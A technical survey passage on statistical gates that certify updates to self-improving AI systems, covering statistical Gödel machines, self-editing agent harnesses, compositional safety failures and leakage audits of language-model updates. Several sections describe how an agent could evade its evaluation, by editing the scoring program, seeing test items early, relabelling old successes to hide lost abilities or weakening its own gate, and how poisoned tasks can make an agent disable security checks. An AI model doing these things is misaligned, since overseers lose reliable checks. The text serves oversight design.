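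An operator who wants to stop a test early needs an anytime-valid test. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain such tests as a betting game. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the candidate is better. For each pair of scores, let X be the candidate's score minus the incumbent's, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The gambler's wealth changes to

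wealth × (1 + λX)

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction at stake. The candidate passes if the wealth ever reaches 1/α.

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, X is zero or negative on average, so the gambler's expected wealth never rises above 1. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 1/α, which happens with probability P. The expected wealth is then at least P/α. Since it cannot exceed 1, P is at most α. This argument does not depend on when or how often the operator looks at the results.

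For example, if λ = 0.5 and we ignore items on which the two versions do equally well, each win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and each loss halves it. With a lifetime budget of 5%, the first attempt has α = 2.5%, so the wealth must reach 40, which takes 10 wins with no losses. The tenth attempt has α = 0.045%, so the wealth must reach 2,200, which takes 19 wins with no losses.

Each candidate has to start with a wealth of 1. In the first version of *SGM*, from October 2025, wealth carried over between candidates. A good candidate might have raised it to 50, and the next could then have reduced it to 25 and still passed a threshold of 20. The theorem in that version therefore did not hold. The revision avoids the problem by giving every attempt its own error rate and its own test.

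### What it costs to detect a one-point gain

A gate can also fix the number of pairs in advance. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value. It gives a number of pairs that is sufficient however the scores vary:

n = 2 × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))² / g²

Here g is the true gain and β is the chance of missing it. The table shows the result for a gain of one percentage point (g = 0.01), an 80% chance of detecting it (β = 0.2) and a lifetime budget of 5%, divided as δ/[k(k + 1)].

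| Attempt | Error rate reserved | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 203,400 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 326,900 |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 453,900 |
| 1,000,000th | 0.000000000005% | 925,600 |

The lifetime guarantee increases the number of pairs needed fairly modestly, since the millionth attempt needs fewer than five times as many as the first. The size of the gain matters much more. Halving the gain quadruples the number of pairs, and gains usually shrink as a system improves.

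The totals are high mainly because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable scores possible. If one version is right and the other wrong on only 10% of the items, a test that counts just those items needs roughly 8,000 pairs at the first attempt and 17,000 at the tenth. That is still a lot if each pair requires a doctor's judgment or a new training run.

### When the gate helped and when it did not

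The revised paper reports three main experiments. In the first, a program chose among seven settings of a standard method for calculating integrals. The program's score was the share of 36 test integrals that it calculated correctly to within 0.001. It repeatedly proposed a nearby setting, and Wu and colleagues used 2,000 runs to compare rules for deciding whether to adopt the proposal.

| Rule | Runs with a bad adoption | Final score | Evaluations per run |
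|---|---|---|---|
| Screening alone | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Screening, then a separate test of each update | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then SGM | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |

SGM prevented the bad adoptions but used 8.9 times the resources of screening alone. Testing each update at a 5% error rate, with no lifetime error budget, did equally well and used slightly fewer resources than SGM. The benefit therefore came from testing on fresh data, not from the error budget. When the required accuracy was ten times stricter, screening alone also made no bad adoptions, so SGM used more resources without any benefit.

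In the second experiment, Wu and colleagues simulated candidates whose known effect was a large gain, a small gain, no change or harm. Each run had 40 rounds. The table shows two of the four settings, which differ in the size of the large gain.

| | Large gain 0.25: separate tests | Large gain 0.25: SGM | Large gain 0.10: separate tests | Large gain 0.10: SGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a non-improving adoption | 3.95% | 0.15% | 3.95% | 0.15% |
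| Useful updates adopted per run | 5.36 | 5.03 | 1.30 | 0.32 |
| Final utility | 1.30 | 1.25 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Pairs used per run | 5,960 | 7,135 | 6,524 | 6,737 |

SGM ended with lower utility in all four settings. It made far fewer wrong adoptions, but nearly all the wrong adoptions it avoided involved updates that changed nothing. Separate tests let through a harmful update in at most one run out of 2,000. In the setting with small gains, SGM missed three-quarters of the useful updates while preventing errors that would rarely have done harm.

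The betting test caused some of the lost updates. It used λ = 0.2, so a win multiplied the wealth by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. A candidate with a gain of 0.10 wins 55% of the time, which is not quite often enough for the wealth to grow in a typical long run. At the tenth attempt, the test had a 4.6% chance of detecting this gain within its limit of 512 observations. But no valid test could have had more than a 14.6% chance at the same error rate, so a better test would have recovered only some of the lost updates.

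The third experiment used a real neural network trained to recognise 100 ImageNet classes. In each round, the proposer made three copies of the incumbent, trained them further at different learning rates and selected the one that performed best on development data. The gate then compared that copy with the incumbent on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of images.

In the first round, only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws and only the incumbent on 954, so the gate adopted the candidate. On images held back for a final check, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. A copy trained for just as long at the old learning rate reached 68.8%, so about a quarter of the gain came from more training. In the second round, the candidate scored 0.4 points higher on the development data, but in the test only the candidate was right on 401 draws and only the incumbent on 405, so the gate kept the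 incumbent. In the final check, the rejected candidate was only 0.04 points ahead.

Both decisions look right, but they were easy, and a 5% test with no lifetime budget would have led to the same ones. Two attempts are too few to show how the gate performs over hundreds of updates. The run replaces weaker evidence from the first version of the paper, which reported certified gains on two other image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Wu and colleagues now say their bounds did not support the CIFAR-10 result, and that the CIFAR-100 gain was 1.5 points on matched pairs, not 5.5.

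With little test data, the gate may reject nearly every update. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) tried two gates, both based on SGM's tests, on language-model agents with 200 validation examples. In 30 runs of 30 rounds each, one gate adopted three updates and the other none. This is unsurprising, because Hoeffding's inequality requires an observed gain of more than 19 points with 200 pairs and an error rate of 2.5%.

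Gao and colleagues instead limit the expected share of adopted updates that are unacceptably worse than the version they replace. This lets more good updates through, but a system that adopts many updates may adopt some harmful ones whose effects can last. Tolerating small losses also relaxes the test, but it reintroduces the bio-creep seen in medical software, where small losses add up over successive updates.

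### Why adoptions may eventually stop

Because later attempts are allowed ever smaller error rates, Wu and colleagues asked whether an SGM can keep adopting updates forever. They proved that it cannot if the amount of evidence at each attempt is limited in a particular way.

1. Imagine that the candidate at attempt k is exactly as good as the incumbent. It then passes with probability at most αₖ.
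2. Suppose that no possible set of test results is more than C times as likely with the real candidate as with this imaginary one. The real candidate then passes with probability at most C × αₖ.
3. Adding up over all attempts, the expected number of adoptions is at most C × δ. Since this is finite, the probability of infinitely many adoptions is zero.

If each attempt consists of N win-or-loss comparisons, C is at most 2ᴺ. With 10 comparisons per attempt and δ = 5%, the expected number of updates the system adopts over its lifetime is at most 51, however good its proposals are. With 512 comparisons, the limit is about 7 × 10¹⁵², which is too high to matter in practice.

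A safe learner can keep improving despite this result if its operator collects more data for later attempts. The Hoeffding formula shows that the amount needed grows slowly as long as the gains stay the same size. Starting a new budget would also let more updates through, but the original lifetime guarantee would no longer hold.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

The theorem guarantees improvement in one average score, so an update can pass while making rare failures worse. It also doesn't limit how much damage a wrongly adopted update can do. The guarantee requires a fixed objective. If the owner changes the score between updates, each update may improve the score in use when it was adopted, but the latest version may still be worse than the first on both the old and the new score.

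For the test to be valid, the gate also has to draw the test items after freezing the candidate, and the items have to represent the cases that matter. In the ImageNet experiment, the gate made new random draws from the same pool of 49,968 images for each test. Wu and colleagues show that this is valid for measuring accuracy on that pool, even if the proposer has seen earlier results. But a system that learned the peculiarities of the pool could keep scoring higher on it without getting better at recognising new pictures. And if conditions change after adoption, the test no longer shows which version is better.

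Finally, the evaluator must stay outside the part of the system that changes, so that the system cannot alter it. Schmidhuber's machine could rewrite its own proof searcher because it first had to prove that the rewrite was useful. An SGM has no such protection. If a candidate can edit the scoring program or find out the test items in advance, it can pass without being any better, and no error budget accounts for that.

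This separation is hard to maintain in agents that rewrite their own prompts and tools, because they may also produce the data and tests used to judge them. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on SGM's gate for such agents, but whether the guarantees still hold for them is left as an open conjecture.

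## Agents that rewrite their own prompts and tools

A language-model agent consists of a model and a *harness*: the prompts, tools, memory and code that determine what the model sees and can do. Many agents can now edit their own harness. After failing at a task, such an agent reads the record of its attempt and rewrites a prompt, repairs a tool or adds a note to its memory. The model's weights don't change, but the edit stays in place for every later task. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) calls this harness self-evolution.

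An edit that fixes one failure can break something that used to work, so developers have added practical checks. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system, MOSS, that tests edits on past failures, asks the user for approval and can restore the old version if the new one fails its health checks. *SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) changes one component at a time and runs the old and new harness on the same tasks. It adopts the edit only if the average score rises by a set margin and neither safety nor ordinary usefulness gets worse. But it sets no error rate, so nothing limits how often a harmful edit passes by chance.

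### When an edit is worth adopting

Cai and colleagues split the effect of an edit into two parts. Let Z be the agent's failure rate, and let rewards run from 0 to 1. Then

change in average reward = L + (1 − Z) × (average change on retained tasks)

*Retained tasks* are tasks the agent used to solve. L is the contribution of the tasks it used to fail, and equals Z times the average change on those tasks. A task that the agent solves on only some runs counts partly in each group.

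Let D be the average size of the changes on retained tasks, counting improvements and losses alike. If D is at most δ, the average change on these tasks cannot be below −δ, so

change in average reward ≥ L − (1 − Z)δ

With a failure rate of 20% and δ = 0.05, an edit is certain to help if L exceeds 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. Because failures are a fifth of the total, the average reward on them has to rise by more than 0.04/0.2 = 0.2.

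Unlike a limit on KL divergence, this condition doesn't restrict how the agent words its answers, so an edit could rephrase every answer and still have D = 0. But because D is an average, with δ = 0.05 the agent could fail completely on a subject that makes up 5% of its retained tasks. Cai and colleagues also give a stricter version, which limits the average change across the worst-affected share of tasks. Using it to protect every group that makes up at least 5% of retained tasks can take about 20 times as much data.

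### A rule with two gates

Nobody knows the true values of L, D and Z, so Cai and colleagues' *Two-Gate* rule uses estimates from test tasks. It adopts an edit if the estimate of L is at least a threshold τ, the estimate of D is at most δ, and

Δ = τ − ε_L − (1 − Ẑ + ε_Z)(δ + ε_D) > 0

Here Ẑ is the measured failure rate, each ε is a margin for error in one estimate, and Δ is the guaranteed gain. The probability that the rule adopts an edit whose true gain is below Δ is at most an error rate set in advance.

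Allowing for measurement error raises the threshold for L and requires many runs. In the example above, suppose that the measured reward on each task, the failure rate and the two averages over sampled tasks are all accurate to within 0.01. The estimate of L must then exceed about 0.097, nearly half of what a perfect edit could achieve, instead of 0.04. By the formula in the proof, measuring the reward on a single task this precisely with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 runs of each version.

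The guaranteed gains of adopted edits add up, and rejected edits change nothing. If the error rates of all the tests add up to at most 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every adopted edit achieves at least its guaranteed gain Δ. With the same probability, three adopted edits with guaranteed gains of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 together raise the average reward by at least 0.06. A statistical Gödel machine guarantees that each adopted update is an improvement, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum gain.

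The agent needs new test records each time it adopts a new version, because the new version fails at different tasks. The reward and the mix of user tasks must also stay the same. If the mix drifts, the guarantee shrinks by the total amount of drift.

### The performance ceiling

As the agent improves, it has fewer failures to fix, but the rule still allows for the maximum permitted damage to retained tasks from every edit. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, L cannot exceed the failure rate Z. With δ = 0.05, the rule can approve an edit only if Z > (1 − Z) × 0.05, so it approves nothing once the agent succeeds at about 95.2% of tasks, even with perfect measurements. With the example's error margins, this limit falls to 91.4% or lower.

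Cai and colleagues' second rule, *Measured-margin*, raises the ceiling by replacing the allowance δ with the losses that each candidate actually shows in testing, plus a margin for error. Suppose an agent succeeds at 96% of its tasks, and an edit fixes half of the remaining failures without harming anything, a gain of 0.02. Two-Gate rejects the edit because the gain would have to exceed 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.048. Measured-margin can adopt it if the combined margins for error are below 0.02.

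A smaller δ would also raise the ceiling, but chance variation makes D look larger than it is. If two identical versions each solve a task half the time, their success rates over three runs differ by 31 percentage points on average. A strict limit on D would therefore reject harmless edits unless the operator ran each task many times.

Small gains take many runs to confirm under any rule. Let u be the distance from a perfect score. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of runs must grow at least in proportion to 1/u. Their test design needs roughly 1/u⁴ runs, so halving u could require 16 times as many. Nobody has shown how many of these runs are avoidable.

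### Good edits that the test could not confirm

Cai and colleagues tested their approach on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. An agent produced 288 candidate edits in three ways. The researchers used a validation test on 48 tasks to choose which edits to adopt, and two passed. They then ran every valid candidate three times on each of 56 other tasks, and 95 of the 288 appeared to meet the target for improvement and retention.

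With so few runs, some of the 95 probably met the target by luck. But a closer check of one rejected edit supported a gain of at least 5.6 percentage points on those 56 tasks. The validation test had too little data to confirm that this edit was good. It estimated the edit's L at 0.146, well above the required 0.05, but the lower confidence bound was only 0.038.

The experiment does not test the guarantee, because its target allowed D to be as high as 0.50, which satisfies the theory's condition only if the agent fails more than 90% of its tasks.

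### Can the agent still learn after many edits?

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask whether a system that keeps changing itself can still learn reliably from a limited number of examples. They call a family of models learnable if some number of examples is enough to find a nearly best model in it, wherever the examples come from.

The answer depends on the family's *capacity*, the largest number of examples it can fit no matter how they are labeled. For instance, a program might sort numbers into two groups by whether a polynomial is positive or negative at each number. With polynomials of degree 9, it can fit any labels on ten examples, even random ones, so a perfect fit to ten examples is no evidence that the program will be right about an eleventh. If the program raises the degree whenever this improves the fit, its capacity has no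 limit.

The theorem states that the system stays learnable if and only if the set of all models it could reach has bounded capacity. If the capacity is bounded, a standard result gives a number of examples sufficient for the whole set. If it is unbounded, no number of examples is enough for every source of data.

Limiting the capacity of each version separately is not enough, because a system can gain capacity by switching between versions. For example, a system with one fixed lookup table has no capacity because it has nothing to choose, but if it can replace that table with any other, it can fit any set of examples.

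Wang and colleagues also call their rule Two-Gate, but it has little in common with Cai and colleagues' rule. The first gate requires the error on validation data to fall by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is a margin for error and τ is the smallest gain worth having. The second requires the new models to belong to a family whose capacity is at most K. The designer must choose this family before seeing the validation data. With high probability, every accepted edit then reduces the true error by at least τ. If the error starts at 20% and τ is one percentage point, the system can accept at most 20 edits.

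This rule can use the same validation data for any number of edits, because ε covers every model in the family at once. But ε grows with the size of the family. A harness of 10,000 characters, at 8 bits each, can take up to 2^80,000 forms. A standard bound would require about 277 million test tasks to estimate the error of every form to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. If the agent may only switch 20 predefined options on or off, about 88,000 tasks are enough, but the agent cannot write a tool that the designer did not foresee.

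The theorem is also a worst-case result. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often do well on new data even though their capacity is far too high for such guarantees. Any program with limited memory has finite capacity, so for real agents the question is whether that capacity is small enough for the available data.

### SEA on 52 programming tasks

Sengupta built statistical gates into a working coding agent, SEA, published in July 2026. The language model stays fixed, but a small adjustable component picks one of several strategy instructions to add to the prompt, and the harness can change, with each version recorded. Separate controllers decide whether to accept each change and log how much of a fixed error budget they have used.

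SEA judges a harness edit by running the old and new harnesses on the same tasks with the same random seeds. It calculates an anytime-valid lower bound on the gain and subtracts a correction for how far the edit shifts the results. It adopts the edit if the corrected bound is no worse than a small tolerated loss. Small losses from repeated edits could therefore add up to the kind of gradual decline seen in medical software.

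The test used 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source Python projects. In the control runs, Sengupta kept the surrounding software and strategy instructions but switched off all of SEA's algorithms. With the algorithms on, the number of bugs fixed rose from 24 to 28 using the model GLM 5.2 and from 29 to 34 using GPT-5.5.

Sengupta had switched off the harness gate to save time, so these gains are not evidence for it. A round with the gate took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for everything else. In a separate run with only this gate, it accepted no edits, so the agent worked exactly as in the control. Yet the agent fixed 36 bugs, compared with 29 in the control. Since this difference of 7 is larger than the reported gains of 4 and 5, and every figure comes from a single run, those gains could be due to chance.

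A smaller result better illustrates the value of testing edits. About half of the agent's proposed code changes could not be applied to the files. SEA tested the obvious repair, which was to remove formatting marks that the model seemed to have copied along with the code. This fixed none of the 34 recorded failures it was tried on, so SEA rejected a repair that a programmer might well have made.

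Sengupta leaves SEA's overall guarantees as conjectures, but points out that if a theorem's assumptions are violated, its proof no longer applies, though its conclusion may still be true.

### Safe edits that are unsafe together

Suppose an agent's memory contains no bank accounts, and its rules let a group of authorised people use any account added there. One edit to the prompt adds Bob to the group, and another edit adds an account to the memory. Each edit is harmless alone, but together they let Bob use the account.

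Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, looked for such cases in an agent based on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They used existing methods to edit its memory, prompts, skills and tools, without trying to make the edits harmful. For each pair of edits, they ran the agent with neither, with each one alone and with both. They included a pair only if the agent was safe without the edits and remained safe and useful with each one alone. For sets of three edits, the agent also had to be safe and useful with every smaller combination.

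| Benchmark | Unsafe pairs | Unsafe pairs with a runtime monitor | Unsafe sets of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, banking tasks | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 2 | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | 0 | Too few qualified |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 1 | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

The 43 unsafe pairs and 18 unsafe sets of three show that approving edits separately is not enough, and that checking all pairs would still miss some failures. The rates do not measure how common the problem is in deployed agents. The 157 banking pairs, for example, come from only 11 different edits and 60 variants of one request for a refund calculation.

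Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. With 20 items in each of three components, there are 9,200 combinations of two or three items from different components, and each new item adds 440. With 100 items in each, there are more than a million.

Zhang and colleagues instead keep a map of combinations that seem likely to matter. When all the parts of a combination come into use, a monitor checks it before the agent acts. Like the Simplex monitor, it checks what the system is about to do instead of trying to approve the learner in advance. The monitor ran safety checks on 20–34% of actions and added 20–33 seconds per task, compared with 81–140 seconds for checking every action. The method has no proof, because a language model helps decide which combinations go on the map.

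The gates described above partly avoid the problem by testing the whole new harness, including all earlier edits. But a test can reveal a dangerous combination only if some test task uses all its parts. If one task in 10,000 does, a test on 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the combination.

### What the agent must not be able to change

All these guarantees, like that of a statistical Gödel machine, fail if the agent can edit the scoring program or see the test tasks in advance. Cai and colleagues' rule also depends on the records of past successes and failures, which it uses to decide which tasks count as retained. An agent that relabelled old successes as failures could hide that it can no longer do those tasks.

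The gate needs the same protection. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for improvement may have an incentive to weaken the gate that limits it. A second gate could protect the first, but it would need protection too. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved this regress, which ends only if some part of the system is fixed or controlled from outside.

*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) recommends keeping the tests and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox, the isolated environment in which it runs. It also recommends that an edited harness have no wider access to files or networks than the version it came from, because a new tool could otherwise let the agent reach the tests. The paper reports that a few poisoned training tasks can lead an agent to write lasting rules that switch off security checks on later, harmless tasks.

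*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) likewise keeps all its safeguards in parts that the agent cannot edit, and recommends that people review the evolved code before using it. SEA guides its search with tests that a model writes from the bug report, and keeps only those that fail on the unrepaired code. It never uses the official tests for this purpose.

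It is less clear whether an agent should be able to edit its own safety rules. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* recommends that a harness never control its own permission boundaries. But in *SafeCoEvo* (2026), the agent that revises the harness may edit a guard policy and a file of lessons about permissions, though not the evaluator, the tools or the running code. A fixed guard cannot adapt to new attacks. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent propose changes to its guard and have a person or a gate outside the agent's control decide whether to adopt them.

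A protected scoring program can still be wrong. Cai and colleagues show that if the score is always within ε of an outcome's true value, the true gain over a whole series of updates is at least the measured gain minus 2ε. With a measured gain of 0.06 and ε = 0.02, the true gain is at least 0.02. With ε = 0.03, the lower bound falls to zero, so it no longer guarantees any improvement. Correcting the scoring program changes the reward, so the operator has to start a new guarantee from that point.

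The language model also has to stay fixed. If its provider replaces it with a new version, the agent's behaviour can change without any edit passing through the gate.

No developer can fully prevent an agent from influencing which tasks users give it. If an update makes an agent worse at tax questions, people may stop asking them, and its average score may rise. Cai and colleagues provide a correction for this, but it requires the operator to know before release how far the update could change what people ask.

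## Certifying where a language model update changes behaviour

The gates for self-editing agents assume that the underlying language model stays fixed. When a developer retrains the model, even a narrow update can change its answers on unrelated subjects. In November 2026, Usama and Qadir published a test that limits leakage, the share of decisions that change outside the region the developer declared.

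### Declaring the region before training

The declared region, which Usama and Qadir call a *change envelope*, can be a fixed category, such as medical questions, or a written description that another model applies to each input. Before training, the developer publishes a hash of the definition, a short code that won't match if anyone later changes the definition. Without this step, a developer could wait to see which decisions changed, draw the region around them and report zero leakage.

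A limit on total change can't replace the declared region. If the region contains a share m of all inputs, then

total change = m × (share of decisions changed inside) + (1 − m) × leakage

Suppose the region holds 10% of inputs. An update that changes half the decisions inside it and none elsewhere changes about 5% of all decisions, and so does one that changes nothing inside it and 5.6% of decisions elsewhere. A limit on the total share of changed decisions therefore doesn't separate a perfectly contained update from a useless one, and a limit of 2% would reject both.

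Total change is more informative when an update should alter very little. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) starts from the fact that two versions can differ in accuracy only on inputs where they give different answers. If they disagree on 1% of inputs, accuracy cannot have fallen by more than one percentage point, and an operator can establish this without knowing any correct answers. In Balachandran's tests, 56% of harmless updates passed without any labels. Where labels were necessary, checking only disagreements took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for checking a random sample.

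Accuracy can hide leakage. The Qwen medical update from the start of this report changed 9.9% of decisions on other subjects. The published figures imply that about 4.4% went from wrong to right, 3.3% went from right to wrong, and 2.2% went from one wrong answer to another. Average accuracy shows only the difference between the first two figures, a gain of 1.1 points.

### An audit without correct answers

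To measure leakage, the operator runs both versions on the same traffic and counts how often their decisions differ on inputs outside the declared region. This requires no labels. The test is anytime-valid, so the operator can stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient.

With a tolerance of 2%, certifying a perfectly contained update with 95% confidence takes at least about 149 queries, because an update with exactly 2% leakage would show no change in 149 queries just under 5% of the time (0.98¹⁴⁹). Usama and Qadir's test needs 172 queries for such a perfectly contained update, or 451 in a version that covers every tolerance at once. If the true leakage is 1%, the two versions typically need 1,070 and 2,340 queries, because they must distinguish 1% from 2%. An operator who instead recalculated an ordinary confidence bound every five queries would wrongly certify a third of updates with exactly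 2% leakage.

The guarantee assumes that the audit queries are random draws from the traffic that matters, and that nobody used them to train or select the update. Audits of this kind also can't certify leakage below the rate at which decisions change through batching alone. Servers process requests in batches, and grouping the requests differently changes how the numbers round. Re-batching changed 0.7% of decisions by the unmodified Qwen model and 0.9% by a Llama model.

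### How far narrow updates spread

Usama and Qadir tested models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 34,136 multiple-choice and classification queries from eleven domains. A model's decision was the answer letter it gave the highest probability. Three of the updates trained models on medical questions, on legal questions, and on a company-style rule to file science and technology news under business.

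With LoRA, the usual method for training with limited compute, only about 7–36% of the decisions these updates changed were inside the declared region. Medical questions made up 18.4% of the queries and 33.5% of the Qwen medical update's changes, about 1.8 times the share expected if the changes were random. News questions made up 8.9% of the queries and 9.7% of the news update's changes, so those changes were hardly concentrated on news at all.

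The news update leaked so much partly because "business" was always option C in the training questions, so the model learned to choose C rather than "business". More than 80% of the leaked changes were switches to option C, whatever it stood for. Shuffling the options during training cut leakage from 21.8% to 7.9%, which is still about ten times the re-batching level.

With the medical and legal updates, most leaked changes were in decisions that had been near-ties. Near-ties changed 50–60% of the time, while the incumbent's most confident decisions almost never changed. A description of the update's subject predicted which outside decisions would change no better than chance. A short trial run predicted these changes well in most cases, but a developer who relied on it to keep leakage to 5% would have to declare 19–40% of all traffic.

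### KL divergence as a warning sign

Usama and Qadir compared 256 trained variants, made with several training methods and six models. Leakage had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the average KL divergence from the incumbent on inputs outside the declared region. One reason is that a decision can change only if the divergence is large enough. Let g be the gap between the incumbent's probabilities for its first and second choices.

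1. For another option to overtake the first choice, the candidate must close a gap of at least g. The first choice's loss and the other option's gain must therefore add up to at least g.
2. The total variation distance between the two versions is then at least g/2.
3. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence is at least twice the square of that distance, or g²/2.

If the incumbent model gives 60% to A and 40% to B, the decision can change only if the divergence is at least 0.02. If it gives 90% and 10%, the divergence must be at least 0.32. This explains why small updates mostly change decisions where the two probabilities were already close.

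A high correlation between leakage and KL divergence is not very surprising, because both compare the same two models on the same inputs. More usefully, developers can screen candidates before the audit, because divergence on a separate set of unlabelled prompts predicted leakage in the audit with a rank correlation of 0.92. Among variants that leaked less than 6%, where the decision to certify is close, the correlation fell to 0.59, so screening cannot replace the audit.

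### Anchoring an update to the incumbent

The usual ways to limit side effects worked poorly because they don't directly constrain the model's behaviour on outside inputs. Shrinking the Qwen news update to a quarter of its size reduced leakage to 4.4%, but also the intended change from 83 to 36 percentage points. Strongly penalising departures from the incumbent model on the training prompts left only 2.4 points of the intended change. Limiting divergence on ordinary chat text barely reduced leakage.

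*Anchoring* applies the constraint to inputs like those it should protect. Training minimises

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + β · E[KL(incumbent ‖ candidate)]

where L_task is the error on the new task, β sets the strength of the constraint, and the average runs over unlabelled prompts. The candidate learns to repeat the incumbent's answer probabilities on these prompts. Earlier researchers used the same kind of penalty to reduce forgetting. The table shows the results with β = 1, where "gain" means the improvement in medical or legal accuracy, or in the share of science and technology articles filed under business.

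| Update | Leakage: ordinary training | Leakage: anchored | Gain in points: ordinary training | Gain in points: anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 9.9% | 3.3% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Qwen, legal | 9.5% | 2.2% | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Qwen, news rule | 21.8% | 1.6% | 82.7 | 84.3 |
| Llama, medical | 15.9% | 5.2% | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Llama, legal | 15.6% | 3.1% | 8.8 | 11.7 |
| Llama, news rule | 30.5% | 2.7% | 83.1 | 83.9 |

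None of the ordinary updates passed an audit with a 5% tolerance, but an anchored version of each passed after 200 to 1,750 unlabelled queries. The Llama medical update needed a stronger β to pass. When Usama and Qadir retrained the anchored updates and tested them on queries they had set aside until the end, all six passed again. Anchoring also cut leakage from 7–15% to below 3% on a model with 72 billion parameters.

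The main drawback of anchored training was that it reduced an already small gain. On a larger set of 6,277 medical questions, ordinary training improved the Qwen model by 2.8 points, while anchored training improved it by 1.5 to 2.2 points, which is between a fifth and nearly half less.

Anchor prompts must have the same format as the traffic they are meant to protect, but their topic is less important. When training adjusted all of a model's weights instead of a small LoRA addition, anchored updates passed audits reliably only at a very low learning rate. Anchored updates to a Mistral model failed most audits at every setting tried.

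### Adding up the leakage of several updates

If the original model and the latest version decide differently on an input outside every declared region, at least one update must have changed that decision, and that change counted as leakage. The share of all inputs that lie outside the declared regions and now get a different decision therefore cannot exceed the sum of the shares that leaked at each update. As in a statistical Gödel machine, the error rates for successive audits shrink so that their total stays within a fixed limit.

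Usama and Qadir applied medical, legal, news and fact-editing updates one after another. With ordinary training, 19.0% of the Qwen model's decisions and 41.1% of the Llama model's had changed outside the declared regions by the end. With anchoring, the figures were 4.3% and 5.8%, well within the certified limits of 12.0% and 17.6%.

This guarantee weakens with every update. If each audit certifies a limit of 5%, the combined limit reaches 100% after twenty updates and no longer rules anything out. The guarantee also protects fewer queries, because it permits any change inside the declared regions, and after the four updates these regions together covered about 41% of the queries. If the developer uses one audit's result to choose which version to keep, the next audit needs fresh queries or a stricter error rate.

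### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Usama and Qadir ran eight matched comparisons, and in each one reinforcement learning leaked less than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal had already proposed an explanation in *RL's Razor* (2025). They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. When the two methods reached similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's old abilities.

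The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%, even when they counted changes to important parameters more heavily, as EWC does.

Their explanation is that a task often has many good solutions, and reinforcement learning tends to find one near the starting point. Suppose a model answers A 50% of the time, B 10% and C 40%, and both A and B are correct. Reinforcement learning samples the model's own answers and rewards the correct ones. The nearest policy that is always correct keeps A five times as likely as B, so it answers A 83% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that use only B instead pushes the model towards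 always answering B. Both policies always answer correctly, but the first has a divergence of 0.51 from the original model and the second has a divergence of 2.30.

Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions and with a right-or-wrong reward, reinforcement learning converges to the nearest perfect policy. The theorem uses the KL divergence from the new policy to the old one, but the divergence in the other direction best predicted forgetting, so the proof supports the explanation but does not fully establish it. More direct support comes from an experiment in which supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the example answers were chosen to keep the image model as close as possible to its original behaviour.

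Later evidence is mixed. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compared training on a model's own outputs with training on outputs from elsewhere. Training on its own outputs did not consistently protect the model, and the learning rate mattered more. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), larger divergence on the training data went with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, although each comparison had only six data points.

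The choice of inputs may explain some of this disagreement. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that KL divergence on an old task's inputs limits how much performance on that task can fall. Limiting divergence on the new task protects the old one only if the two sets of inputs are similar. This agrees with Usama and Qadir's finding that a penalty on the training prompts was a poor substitute for anchoring. Developers should therefore measure divergence on the inputs they want to protect. If they can't list those inputs, they can use divergence on the new task as a rough proxy.

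### Models that teach themselves

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but developers often have only example answers. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses a model as its own teacher. The teacher copy sees an example answer to each question. The student copy writes an answer without seeing the example, and training moves its word probabilities towards the teacher's.

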